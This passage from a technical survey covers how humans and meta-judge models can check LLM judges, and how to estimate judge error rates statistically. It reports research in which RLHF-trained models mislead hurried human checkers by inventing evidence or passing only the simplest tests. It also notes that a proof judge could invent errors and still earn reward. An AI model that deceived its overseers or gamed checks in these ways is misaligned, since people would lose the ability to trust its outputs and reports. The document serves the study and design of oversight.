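The closest test of what a checker should see comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a judge that searches the web and decides whether a sentence written by Gemini is accurate. They recruited people online to check the same sentences and divided these checkers into ten groups that saw different parts of the judge's output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the judge was least confident, and the judge was right on 60.5% of them.

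| What people saw | People's accuracy when the judge was right | People's accuracy when the judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of the judge's output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than people with no help when the judge was right, and no worse when it was wrong (the small gain in the second column could be chance). Adding the judge's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the judge was right, but people also accepted more of its mistakes, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help. Showing people two full explanations for opposite verdicts avoided the extra mistakes but did not improve accuracy.

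The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool scored 82.7% without help on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with the verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than no help. An operator therefore can't assume that an aid that helped checkers as beginners still helps them once they are experienced.

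These results come from sentences on which the judge was often wrong. When a judge is right 95% of the time, a checker who agrees too readily does less damage to overall accuracy, but still misses the errors the check is meant to find.

### Whether the explanation makes checking cheaper

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) explain such mixed results by arguing that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like.

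This fits most of the evidence. A student can check an explanation of a logic question against the text of the question, but has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted piece of code. The quotations in the DeepMind study saved people from searching.

Two results fit less well. Expert explanations of the logic questions helped students less than ChatGPT-5's did, although students could presumably check both against the same text. In the DeepMind study, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts also had the quotations, so they could have checked just as much, but it seems they often didn't. Making verification possible is not enough if the same screen shows a conclusion the checker can simply accept.

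Time pressure should make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model, which also argued for its answer, had been trained to get high scores from a second model that imitated human approval. This training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, but hardly improved the model's accuracy. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

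Even easy verification can fail, because a checker who always runs the same simple tests can catch only the errors those tests expose. In a programming version of the experiment, people had ten minutes and could run the code. A pilot study had found that they typically wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. False accepts rose by 18.3 percentage points.

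Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the passages. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

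They did not repeat the human part of the study. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore still evidence that hurried people accept more wrong answers when the arguments for them become more convincing. They are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. (AI judges have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations reduced 14 judges' rejections of wrong answers by about 13 points on average.)

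### Asking for a witness

One way to apply Fok and Weld's argument is to require a judge that fails an answer to supply something that proves the error. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this a witness. It might be a counterexample, a failing test, or two statements in the answer that contradict each other. The checker applies

Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

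where *w* is the witness, *q* the question, *a* the answer and *B* the time or effort available. Checking the witness should require only a small part of the answer.

In the refund example, "the answer is inaccurate" gives the checker nothing to verify. A witness would include quotations of the 30-day rule and the delivery date, 3 March, along with the date 30 days later, 2 April. The checker could then verify it with one line of the policy and a calendar, without having to trust the judge.

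Marro and colleagues tested the approach on mathematics questions that eight models wrote and answered. The models challenged 618 answers. Panels of other models unanimously upheld 566 of the challenges and rejected 10, which left just over 40 for people with postgraduate degrees in mathematics or computer science. Including preliminary work, people settled 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each. So checking a witness can still be slow, at least when the models disagree. No group checked answers without witnesses, so the experiment doesn't show how much time witnesses save.

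If a careful checker upholds a witness, the answer is wrong, but an answer with no witness may still contain an error that the judge missed. Marro and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing answers to the same question that no model had refuted. The answers were incompatible in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. Most of the incompatible pairs involved weak models, but the comparison can't detect an error that both answers share.

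A witness therefore works better for failing verdicts than for passing ones. For a pass, a judge can list the requirements it checked and quote the passage that meets each one, which at least makes a missing requirement easier to spot. Neither approach helps much with matters of taste.

### Labelling before reading

A checker who reads the rationale first may have little chance of noticing that the verdict is wrong. In the PRIMEAPE test, rationales for wrong verdicts (those that differed from one annotator's preference) rarely pointed to the other answer. But Mikhailov and colleagues did not ask their readers whether the rationales were good or convincing, so the test doesn't show that the readers would have agreed with the rationales.

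Rationales for wrong verdicts did differ from the others in one respect. By an automatic measure, they covered 21% to 23% of the annotators' reasoning, compared with 36% to 39% for rationales for correct verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues did not validate this measure against human judgments. If the difference is real, though, a checker can see it only by having reasons of their own to compare with the judge's. This is an argument for the following order:

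1. Show the checker the item, the grading instructions and any source documents. The checker records a label, a one-line reason, and how sure they are.
2. Lock that label, then reveal the verdict and the rationale.
3. The checker looks up each fact that the rationale cites and marks it true, false or impossible to check.
4. The checker records a final label. If it differs from the first, they name the verified fact that changed their mind, or write "none".
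5. A second trusted person, who has not seen the verdict or the rationale, settles the items on which the checker changed their mind.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it. Deciding first may also make people stubborn. In the visual puzzle study, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence in their own answer was 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when it was 5. Sticking with a confident answer is reasonable if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it leads them to keep wrong answers.

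The form's main advantage is that it records both kinds of change. In an invented example, a checker reviews 200 items with known correct labels. The judge is right on 160, and the checker's first labels are right on 150. After reading the rationales, the checker changes 42 labels.

| Change (invented counts) | Checker named a verified fact | Checker wrote "none" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 24 | 4 | 28 |
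| From right to wrong | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The checker's accuracy rises from 75% to 82%. The 7-point gain has a standard error of 3.2 points by the formula for comparing reasoning modes, so it is probably real. An operator who looked only at accuracy would keep showing the rationales.

The judge was wrong on 40 items, and the checker caught 28 of these errors in the first labels. In all 14 changes from right to wrong, the checker had disagreed with a wrong verdict and then accepted it. In two other cases, the checker had agreed with a wrong verdict and then rejected it after finding that the rationale cited a false fact. The checker therefore caught only 28 − 14 + 2 = 16 of the judge's errors in the final labels, even though those labels were more accurate overall.

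The third and fourth steps address this problem. If the operator counts a change only when the checker has named a verified fact, 24 corrections and 2 new errors remain. Accuracy is then 172 out of 200, or 86%, and the labels again catch 28 of the judge's errors. With real checkers, this rule may not separate corrections from new errors so well, since people can also look up a true fact and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

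Some of the changes may not be due to the rationale. The checker might defer to the verdict alone, as the students with the visual puzzles mostly did, or notice something on a second look. To separate these effects, the operator can reveal the verdict first and ask for another label before revealing the rationale, and on a few items ask the checker to look again without revealing anything.

A judge that is right 95% of the time will give only about 10 wrong verdicts on 200 randomly chosen items, too few to show how often its rationales mislead checkers. To get more, the operator can take items with known labels, have a model write a plausible rationale for the wrong verdict on each, and mix them in with the rest. The checkers should know that the set contains planted errors, but not which items they are.

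## Choosing which verdicts people check

People can usually check only a small share of a judge's verdicts, so the operator has to choose which ones to send them. The operator needs a random selection to measure how often the judge fails, but should send the most doubtful verdicts if the aim is to correct as many failures as possible. A failure rate calculated from the doubtful verdicts alone will be wrong for the judge's verdicts as a whole.

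### How many checks a rare failure takes

Suppose a judge fails on 1% of its verdicts and a person checks *n* of them at random. The chance of seeing no failure is 0.99ⁿ, so it takes 299 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a failure rate of 5% it takes 59 checks, and at 0.1% it takes 2,995.

If 300 random checks turn up no failures, the judge's true failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a judge with a higher rate would almost certainly have produced at least one. The upper limit on the rate after *n* checks without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so 30 such checks only put the rate below about 10%. One failure in 300 checks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

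These limits assume that the checker recognises every failure. In the previous section's invented review of 200 items, the checker caught 28 of the judge's 40 errors, or 70%. If a checker like that finds no failures in 300 checks, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1.4% rather than 1%.

### From random checks to a weighted estimate

An operator who knows something about where failures tend to occur can do better than a purely random sample.

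1. **Define a failure.** It may be a wrong verdict, or a right verdict with a bad rationale. Count the two separately, and have checkers record their own label before they see the judge's.
2. **Draw a random base sample from all the verdicts.** This needs no theory about where the failures are, so it can turn up kinds that nobody expected.
3. **Divide the rest into groups** that probably have different failure rates. Use only what is known before anyone checks, such as the verdict, the judge's certainty or the topic.
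4. **Sample each group at random, at a known rate.** The rate can differ between groups but should never be zero.
5. **Weight the results** by the size of each group.
6. **Compare the result with a trigger for action**, which the operator should set before the checking starts.

In an invented example, a judge has produced 10,000 verdicts, and the operator can have 300 of them checked. For now, only wrong verdicts count as failures. The base sample of 100 happens to contain 70 confident passes, 10 unsure passes and 20 fails. The operator then adds 80 random checks from the confident passes, 65 from the unsure passes and 55 from the fails.

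| Group | Verdicts | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident passes | 7,000 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 140 |
| Unsure passes | 1,000 | 75 | 15 | 20% | 200 |
| Fails | 2,000 | 75 | 9 | 12% | 240 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 27 | | 580 |

The weighted error rate is

*e* = Σ *W* × *p* = 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 5.8%

where *W* is a group's share of all verdicts and *p* is its error rate. Simply dividing the 27 errors by the 300 checks gives 9%, which is wrong because unsure passes make up a quarter of the checks but only a tenth of the verdicts.

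The standard error is

√( Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *n* is the number of checks in the group. This comes to 1.2 points, so the 95% interval is 5.8% plus or minus about 2.3 points, or 3.5% to 8.1%. A simple random sample of 300 would have given about 2.6 points either way.

The estimate for a single group is much rougher. Three errors in 150 checks are compatible with an error rate from 0.4% to 5.7%, or 30 to 400 errors among the confident passes. The formula also fails when the checks find no errors in a group, since it then treats that group's rate as exactly zero. If all 150 of the confident passes checked had been right, up to 2% of the group could still have been wrong.

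The same weights work for bad rationales. If people also found 15, 12 and 6 right verdicts with bad rationales, these would make up 10.2% of all verdicts.

If the operator had decided to act when the error rate exceeded 5%, this result would be ambiguous, because the estimate is above 5% but the interval includes 5%. The rule therefore has to specify whether to compare the estimate or one end of the interval with 5%. Acting only when the whole interval is above 5% avoids false alarms but lets a bad judge run for longer. Acting unless the whole interval is below 5% is safer when wrong verdicts do harm. The action here might be to have people check the other 925 unsure passes, which would lower the error rate to about 3.8% if they caught every error. A single severe failure, such as passing dangerous medical advice, should trigger action regardless of the error rate.

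How the operator divides the checks among groups of answers can substantially affect the error in the estimate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated such samples for GPT-5.5's exam answers, 80.5% of which were right. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. When they divided 200 labels equally among the groups, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 points. When they divided the labels in proportion to group size, it was typically off by 2.46 points.

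A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than having no groups. Most of the answers were in the high-confidence groups, and equal division put too many labels in the small groups. In theory, the best number of checks for a group is proportional to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), but the operator doesn't yet know the error rates this depends on. In the simulation, knowing them would only have reduced the error from 2.46 to 2.41 points. Proportional sampling is therefore a sensible default, with extra checks for a group if the base sample suggests a high error rate.

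### Confident errors and when to pass a case to a person

If the operator in the invented case had used all 300 checks on unsure passes, people would have found about 60 errors instead of 27. That would be better for correcting verdicts, but the operator would have learned nothing about the confident passes, which contain an estimated 140 errors, or 41% of all the bad answers the judge let through.

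Picking out rationales that look odd has the same weakness. Mikhailov and colleagues found that rationales for wrong verdicts usually fit those verdicts. The 14-day rationale in the refund example seems sound unless the checker opens the policy.

A common way to detect uncertain verdicts is to run the judge several times and pass the case to a person if the runs disagree. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* with Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on pupils' short answers to science questions. They ran the judge ten times per answer and varied how many runs had to agree for the grade to stand, from effectively six to all ten.

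With two possible grades, tightening the threshold reduced the share of answers the judge graded from 98.2% to 85.6%, and its accuracy on those answers rose from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five possible grades, the share fell from 92.8% to 54% and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%. The next table converts these figures into counts per 1,000 answers.

| Effect of the strictest threshold, per 1,000 answers | Two possible grades | Five possible grades |
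|---|---|---|
| Extra answers sent to people | 126 | 388 |
| Wrong grades among those | 60 | 184 |
| Wrong grades that the judge kept | 162 | 194 |

Nearly half of the extra answers had wrong grades, so disagreement was a good reason to involve a person. But with two possible grades, the judge graded 162 answers wrong all ten times. Running it more often would not have exposed most of these errors.

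The threshold should depend on what an error costs. Passing a case to a person is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *d* the chance that the person would catch the error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of a check. If an uncaught error costs ten times as much as a check and people catch 70% of errors, the threshold is *p* = 1 / (10 × 0.7), or 14%. In the invented case, unsure passes (20%) would then go to a person and fails (12%) would not. Since false accepts and false rejects may do different amounts of harm, they can have different thresholds.

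The value of *p* should come from checked verdicts, because a model's stated confidence is often too high. All eight models that Choi and colleagues tested on a set of questions with images were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap, with average confidence 10 points above its accuracy. Another model's gap was nearly 60 points. Confidence scores can still be useful for grouping verdicts, as long as answers with higher scores tend to be right more often.

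Whatever the threshold, people should still check a random sample of the verdicts that fall below it. Otherwise, the operator has no way to notice if the confident verdicts become less accurate.

### Combining judge verdicts with human labels

The weighted estimate measures the judge's error rate, but the operator often wants to know something else, such as what share of a chatbot's answers are good. A judge can grade every answer, but its pass rate is biased. People's labels are closer to the truth, but there are too few of them to give a precise estimate.

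Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

*θ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *ŷᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *ŷⱼ*)

The first term is the judge's pass rate on the *N* answers that only the judge graded, where *ŷ* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term is the average difference between the human label *y* and the judge's verdict on the *n* answers that people also labelled, so it cancels the judge's bias on average. This works however biased the judge is, provided that people label a random sample of the same answers.

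In an invented example, the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and people label another 200 at random.

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 146 | 16 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 34 |

People pass 150 of the 200 (75%) and the judge passes 162 (81%), so the judge is 6 points too lenient. The estimate is 80% − 6% = 74%. Its variance is

Var(*ŷ*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *ŷ*)/*n* = 0.16/10,000 + 0.0964/200

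which gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 80% | ±0.8 points, but biased |
| Human labels alone | 75% | ±6 points |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | 73.5% | ±6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% | ±4.4 points |

To reach ±4.4 points with human labels alone, people would have to label about 376 answers instead of 200.

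The third row uses Lee and colleagues' formula from the first section. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than that formula in large samples. The formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates and does not use the number of labelled answers that were good. Its one advantage is that it allows the labelled set to contain a different proportion of bad answers from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

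*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score applies to a whole query. It also tests the method on a live comparison of two systems.

### How many labels a judge can save

Having the judge grade more answers eventually stops helping, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the limit. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most

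*τ* = 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

They then proved that if the judge agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, *ρ*² is at most one half, so *τ* is at most 2. Such a judge can save at most half of the human labels, no matter how many answers it grades.

The proof also assumes that verdicts and labels are yes or no, that people label a simple random sample, and that the method gives an unbiased estimate without using the content of the questions. If the judge makes only a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to 2/*ε*, so a judge with half as many mistakes could in principle save up to three quarters of the labels.

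High agreement does not guarantee large savings. In the example above, the judge agrees with people on 90% of answers, *ρ*² is 0.52, and the limit is 2.08. The limit can exceed 2 because the judge is right more often than the chatbot.

Suppose a better chatbot gives good answers 92% of the time and the judge still agrees with people on 90% of them all, with 10 errors in each direction among the 200 labelled answers. *ρ*² drops to 0.10 and the limit falls to 1.11, so 200 labels are worth at most 223. Most of the agreement comes from the judge passing good answers, which nearly any judge would do.

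For this chatbot, the basic formula even makes things worse. The margin is 4.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the human labels alone. The remedy is to mix the two estimates:

*θ̂*(*λ*) = *λ* × (prediction-powered estimate) + (1 − *λ*) × (average of the human labels)

The best *λ* here is about 0.31, which gives a margin of 3.6 points. With the best *λ*, the mixture never has a larger variance than the human labels alone. In practice *λ* must also be estimated from the labels, and the estimate may be inaccurate when there are few of them.

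Dorner and colleagues found that real savings were often well below the limit. On exam questions and on MT-Bench, *τ* stayed under 2, except when the strongest judges of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The proof doesn't depend on the models' age, so newer judges can save more only if they are clearly better at grading than the evaluated models are at answering.

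Choi and colleagues had eight models grade each other's answers and found that the judge would save human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. The best pair was GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, where each human label used with the judge was as informative as 1.45 labels without it. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but the operator would have needed four times as many labels as without a judge. These results are worse than they had to be, because Choi and colleagues used the correction for error rates. With the mixture above, *λ* would be near zero for a judge of little use.

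### Choosing checks as the results come in

Two methods from 2026 choose the next check according to what earlier checks found. They have different aims.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct as many verdicts as possible. For a judge that compares two answers, the system estimates the chance that people would agree with each verdict. It starts from a few human labels and numerical features a reward model produces for the two answers. It then adjusts the estimates for unchecked verdicts that resemble checked ones, sends uncertain verdicts to people, and repeats. Finally, it reverses the verdicts it classifies as wrong.

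The table compares results on coding questions with those of four standard machine-learning methods trained on a fixed 20% of the human labels.

| Judge | Original accuracy | AURA | Human checks | Other methods | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 67.2% | about 101 | 59.5–63.2% | 590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 77.7% | about 279 | 53.8–59.2% | 1,777 |

The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is large, though AURA's results for it varied by nearly 10 points between runs. The choice of checks may also have contributed little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AURA raised accuracy by 3.3 points with its own choice of checks and by 2.8 points with random ones. Most of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the reward model's features.

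AURA doesn't estimate the judge's error rate. An operator can't get that rate directly from the checked verdicts either, because the system chose them for being uncertain.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim for an estimate that the operator can trust whenever they look at it. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one planned look. Suppose an operator draws a new sample every week and raises an alarm if the whole interval is above 5%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, each week has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is 73%. With Gao and colleagues' method, there is a 95% chance that the intervals at all looks contain the true value, so the operator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

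Their system gives each item its own chance of a human check and then decides at random. The core of the estimate is the average over all items, checked or not, of

*m* + (*R*/*π*) × (*y* − *m*)

Here *m* is a prediction of the human label from the judges' output, *π* is the chance that an item is checked, and *R* is 1 if it is checked and 0 if not. Suppose the prediction for a bad answer (*y* = 0) is 0.9 and the chance of a check is 10%. The item contributes 0.9 when it is not checked and 0.9 − 10 × 0.9 = −8.1 when it is. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0, which is the correct label even though the prediction was badly wrong.

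Biased judges therefore make the estimate less precise but don't invalidate it. This holds only if every item has some minimum chance of being checked. If people never checked confident verdicts, errors in those verdicts would go uncorrected.

The system learns from earlier checks which items have human labels that are hard to predict, and it checks those items more often. In simulations, this took 10.4% fewer human labels than giving every item the same chance of being checked. Choosing items on which the judges seemed unsure did about as well as giving every item the same chance, and choosing items on which several judges disagreed did markedly worse. Judges can disagree about an item that people find easy, or all agree on a wrong answer.

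Gao and colleagues also measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The rate was about 62%. Three cheaper models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the predictions. Their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate the rate with an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. On two collections of news texts, it needed 15% and 17% fewer labels for an interval of that width.

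Being able to look at the results at any time requires people to check many more comparisons. For one planned look, an ordinary random sample of about 360 comparisons would have given an interval of the same width. The method makes sense for continuous monitoring, but not for a single report.

It also assumes that the human labels are correct and that nothing changes over time. The second assumption is awkward because detecting change is one of the main reasons to monitor a judge. Even a small edit to the prompt can make old checks useless. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a test that changed only the examples in the judge's prompt and kept the graded answers the same. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one set of questions rose by 26.8 points, but the judge agreed with people no more than before. Using an equally large majority of rejections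 had no such effect. After any change to the prompt, the model or the source of the answers, the operator should start a new sample.

### Checking single claims within a rationale

A person doesn't have to check every factual claim in a rationale. If a rationale has 8 claims and 1 is false, checking 2 at random finds the false one 25% of the time. If 2 are false, the chance of finding at least one is 46%.

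How many claims people should check in each rationale depends on what they want to estimate. To estimate what share of claims are false, they should check a few claims in many rationales, since false claims tend to occur in the same rationales. If the correlation between claims in the same rationale is 0.2, for example, 200 checks spread over 100 rationales give as much precision as about 167 independent checks, while 200 checks covering every claim in 25 rationales give only as much as 83. Checked claims from rationales with more claims need more weight. Spreading checks over more rationales takes longer, because the checker has to read the question and answer for each one, so the second claim in a rationale takes less time to check than the first. To estimate what share of rationales contain any false claim, people should check every claim in the rationales they sample.

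Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, suggest another benefit, which is that the threat of random checks could discourage false claims. They simulated a trader that proposes deals to a risk manager, with GPT-4.1 in both roles. The trader attached up to four claims, for instance that the risk was within the limit, and the risk manager checked some of them at random. Lying doesn't pay if

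*P* × (*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*

where *P* is the chance of detection, *V* the gain from getting a bad deal approved, and *L* the penalty for being caught. (This leaves out any difference in the cost of writing the two explanations.)

The trader seems to have been mostly honest for reasons other than the checks. Bad deals stayed below 1% of approvals even without any checks, and made up about 1% or less whether the risk manager checked one, two or four claims. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that checking a single claim is enough of a deterrent, but by their own formula, *P* has to be at least one third when the gain is 1 and the penalty is 2. The risk manager checked only 30% of proposals, so *P* could not exceed 0.3.

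The single-claim result is also suspicious. Checks of all four claims failed 26% of the time, so checks of one random claim should fail at least a quarter as often, or about 6% of the time, but none of them failed.

Checks can deter a judge only if it is told about them and penalized for failing one, which is not true of an ordinary prompted judge. For an ordinary prompted judge, checking single claims only measures their accuracy. Because the checks cover only what the rationale contains, a rationale that leaves out the decisive reason can pass them all.

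## Adding a second model to check the first model's rationale

A second model, or meta-judge, can read all of a judge's rationales, whereas people can read only a sample. If the meta-judge has reference reasons, it only has to compare them with the rationale. New verdicts come without reference reasons, so the meta-judge must determine whether the stated reasons are true and whether they justify the verdict. Silva and colleagues describe systems that discard judgments the meta-judge scores badly, systems that pick the best of several judgments, and systems that combine several judgments into a new one.

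### How DeepSeekMath-V2 penalised invented errors

The clearest example comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to mark proofs. The judge listed a proof's errors and then scored it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts had scored the same proofs, and the judge's reward during training was

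*F* × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|)

where *s′* is the judge's score, *s* is the expert's score, and *F* is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 if not. A judge could therefore give a flawed proof the right score, invent the errors in its rationale, and still earn the full reward.

To prevent this, experts marked a set of the judge's rationales, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-judge on those marks. The meta-judge reads the problem, the proof and the rationale, and checks whether each reported error exists and whether the errors justify the score. Its mark, *M*, is 0 if none of the reported errors is valid and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are valid, *M* is 1, or 0.5 if the score doesn't fit them. The judge's reward became

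*F* × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *M*

In this invented example, a proof deserves 0 because one of its main steps is false.

| Judge's output | Reward without the meta-judge | *M* | Reward with the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0, reports the false step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores 0, reports the false step and an invented error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores 0, reports only invented errors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
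| Scores 0.5, reports the false step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scores 1, reports no errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the new reward, the average quality of the judge's rationales on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-judge that measured this quality also supplied the reward, so part of the gain may come from the judge learning what the meta-judge accepts. Experts could have settled this by grading a sample of rationales from before and after the new reward was introduced.

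The last row of the table shows a further limit. Under its instructions, the meta-judge must treat a rationale that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. It can therefore catch errors that the judge invents, but not errors that the judge misses.

### Labelling proofs automatically

Shao and colleagues dealt with missed errors by running the judge many times on each proof. They needed scores for new proofs to continue the training, and experts took longer to provide them as the problems got harder. Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, so they automated the labelling with this rule:

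1. The judge marks the proof *n* times.
2. The meta-judge checks each rationale that reports an error *m* times. The rationale counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the rationales with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no rationale that reports an error is valid, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof is left out or goes to an expert.

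Suppose *n* is 8, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2. For each of four invented proofs, the judge gives a score of 1 five times, 0.5 once and 0 twice. The meta-judge then makes 15 checks per proof, five for each of the three rationales that report errors.

| Valid rationales | Label |
|---|---|
| Both that scored 0 | 0 |
| Only one that scored 0 | No label: leave out or ask an expert |
| Only the one that scored 0.5 | No label: leave out or ask an expert |
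| None | 1 |

In the first case, the proof gets a 0 even though five of the eight runs found nothing wrong with it. This makes sense because an error that most checks confirm is stronger evidence than a run that found none.

Running the judge eight times helps a lot if a single run often misses errors. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of finding a particular fatal error, and the meta-judge always confirms it. At least two of the eight runs will then find the error 74% of the time, and the proof gets the right label. Exactly one run finds it 20% of the time, which leaves the proof without a label. No run finds it in the other 6% of cases, and the proof wrongly gets a 1. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. More runs won't help if the judge can't recognise the error at all. The next section covers this problem of shared blind spots.

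In the last two rounds of training, this rule replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. But experts had scored the first proofs and marked the rationales used to train the meta-judge, and they assessed the finished system's competition proofs.

### Whether the meta-judge should regrade the answer

A meta-judge can grade the answer again or check only the judge's reasons. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with 888 expert-annotated proofs. Its meta-judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared each judge's rationale with the expert's comments and was instructed not to grade the proof itself. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

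When gpt-oss-120b judged the proofs itself, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. If it had regraded the proofs as a meta-judge, it would probably have approved many rationales that missed serious errors. A weak judge can therefore be a good meta-judge if it has reference reasons, but we can't infer much from this about how well it would do without them.

Grading the reasons as well as the verdicts lowered most judges' results. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but scored 55.1 when the meta-judge also graded its reasons. A correct rejection with poor reasons still earned half credit, so the difference between these figures is not the share of wrong reasons. On average, GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about 0.75, the mark for finding the first fatal error but missing a smaller one or adding a minor false complaint.

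GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Even a perfect meta-judge that tests only the stated reasons could correct at most the 95 false rejects, because the false accepts come with no complaint to test. In 94 of the 95, GPT-5.5 had been too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. The meta-judge would therefore have to check whether each reported fault matters, as well as whether it exists.

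The meta-judge should probably treat pass and fail verdicts differently. For a fail, it can test the stated faults one by one. For a pass, it has to look for faults itself, which means judging the answer again and takes about as much work as the first judgment.

### Leaving out the first score

A meta-judge that regrades an answer should not see the first judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4, the pass mark.

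Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it scored at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 on one creative writing task, an earlier score of 3.9 had nearly the same effect as a score of 1. Telling the model that a text had failed before seems to have affected its score more than how badly the text had failed.

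In a second test, which is closer to meta-judging, GPT-4.1 reclassified marketing messages that an older model had sorted into three compliance categories. Among 222 messages with a wrong label, it chose the right category 21.6% of the time when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. On 219 other messages, showing it a false label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A meta-judge that sees the first verdict may therefore miss about half of the errors it would otherwise correct.

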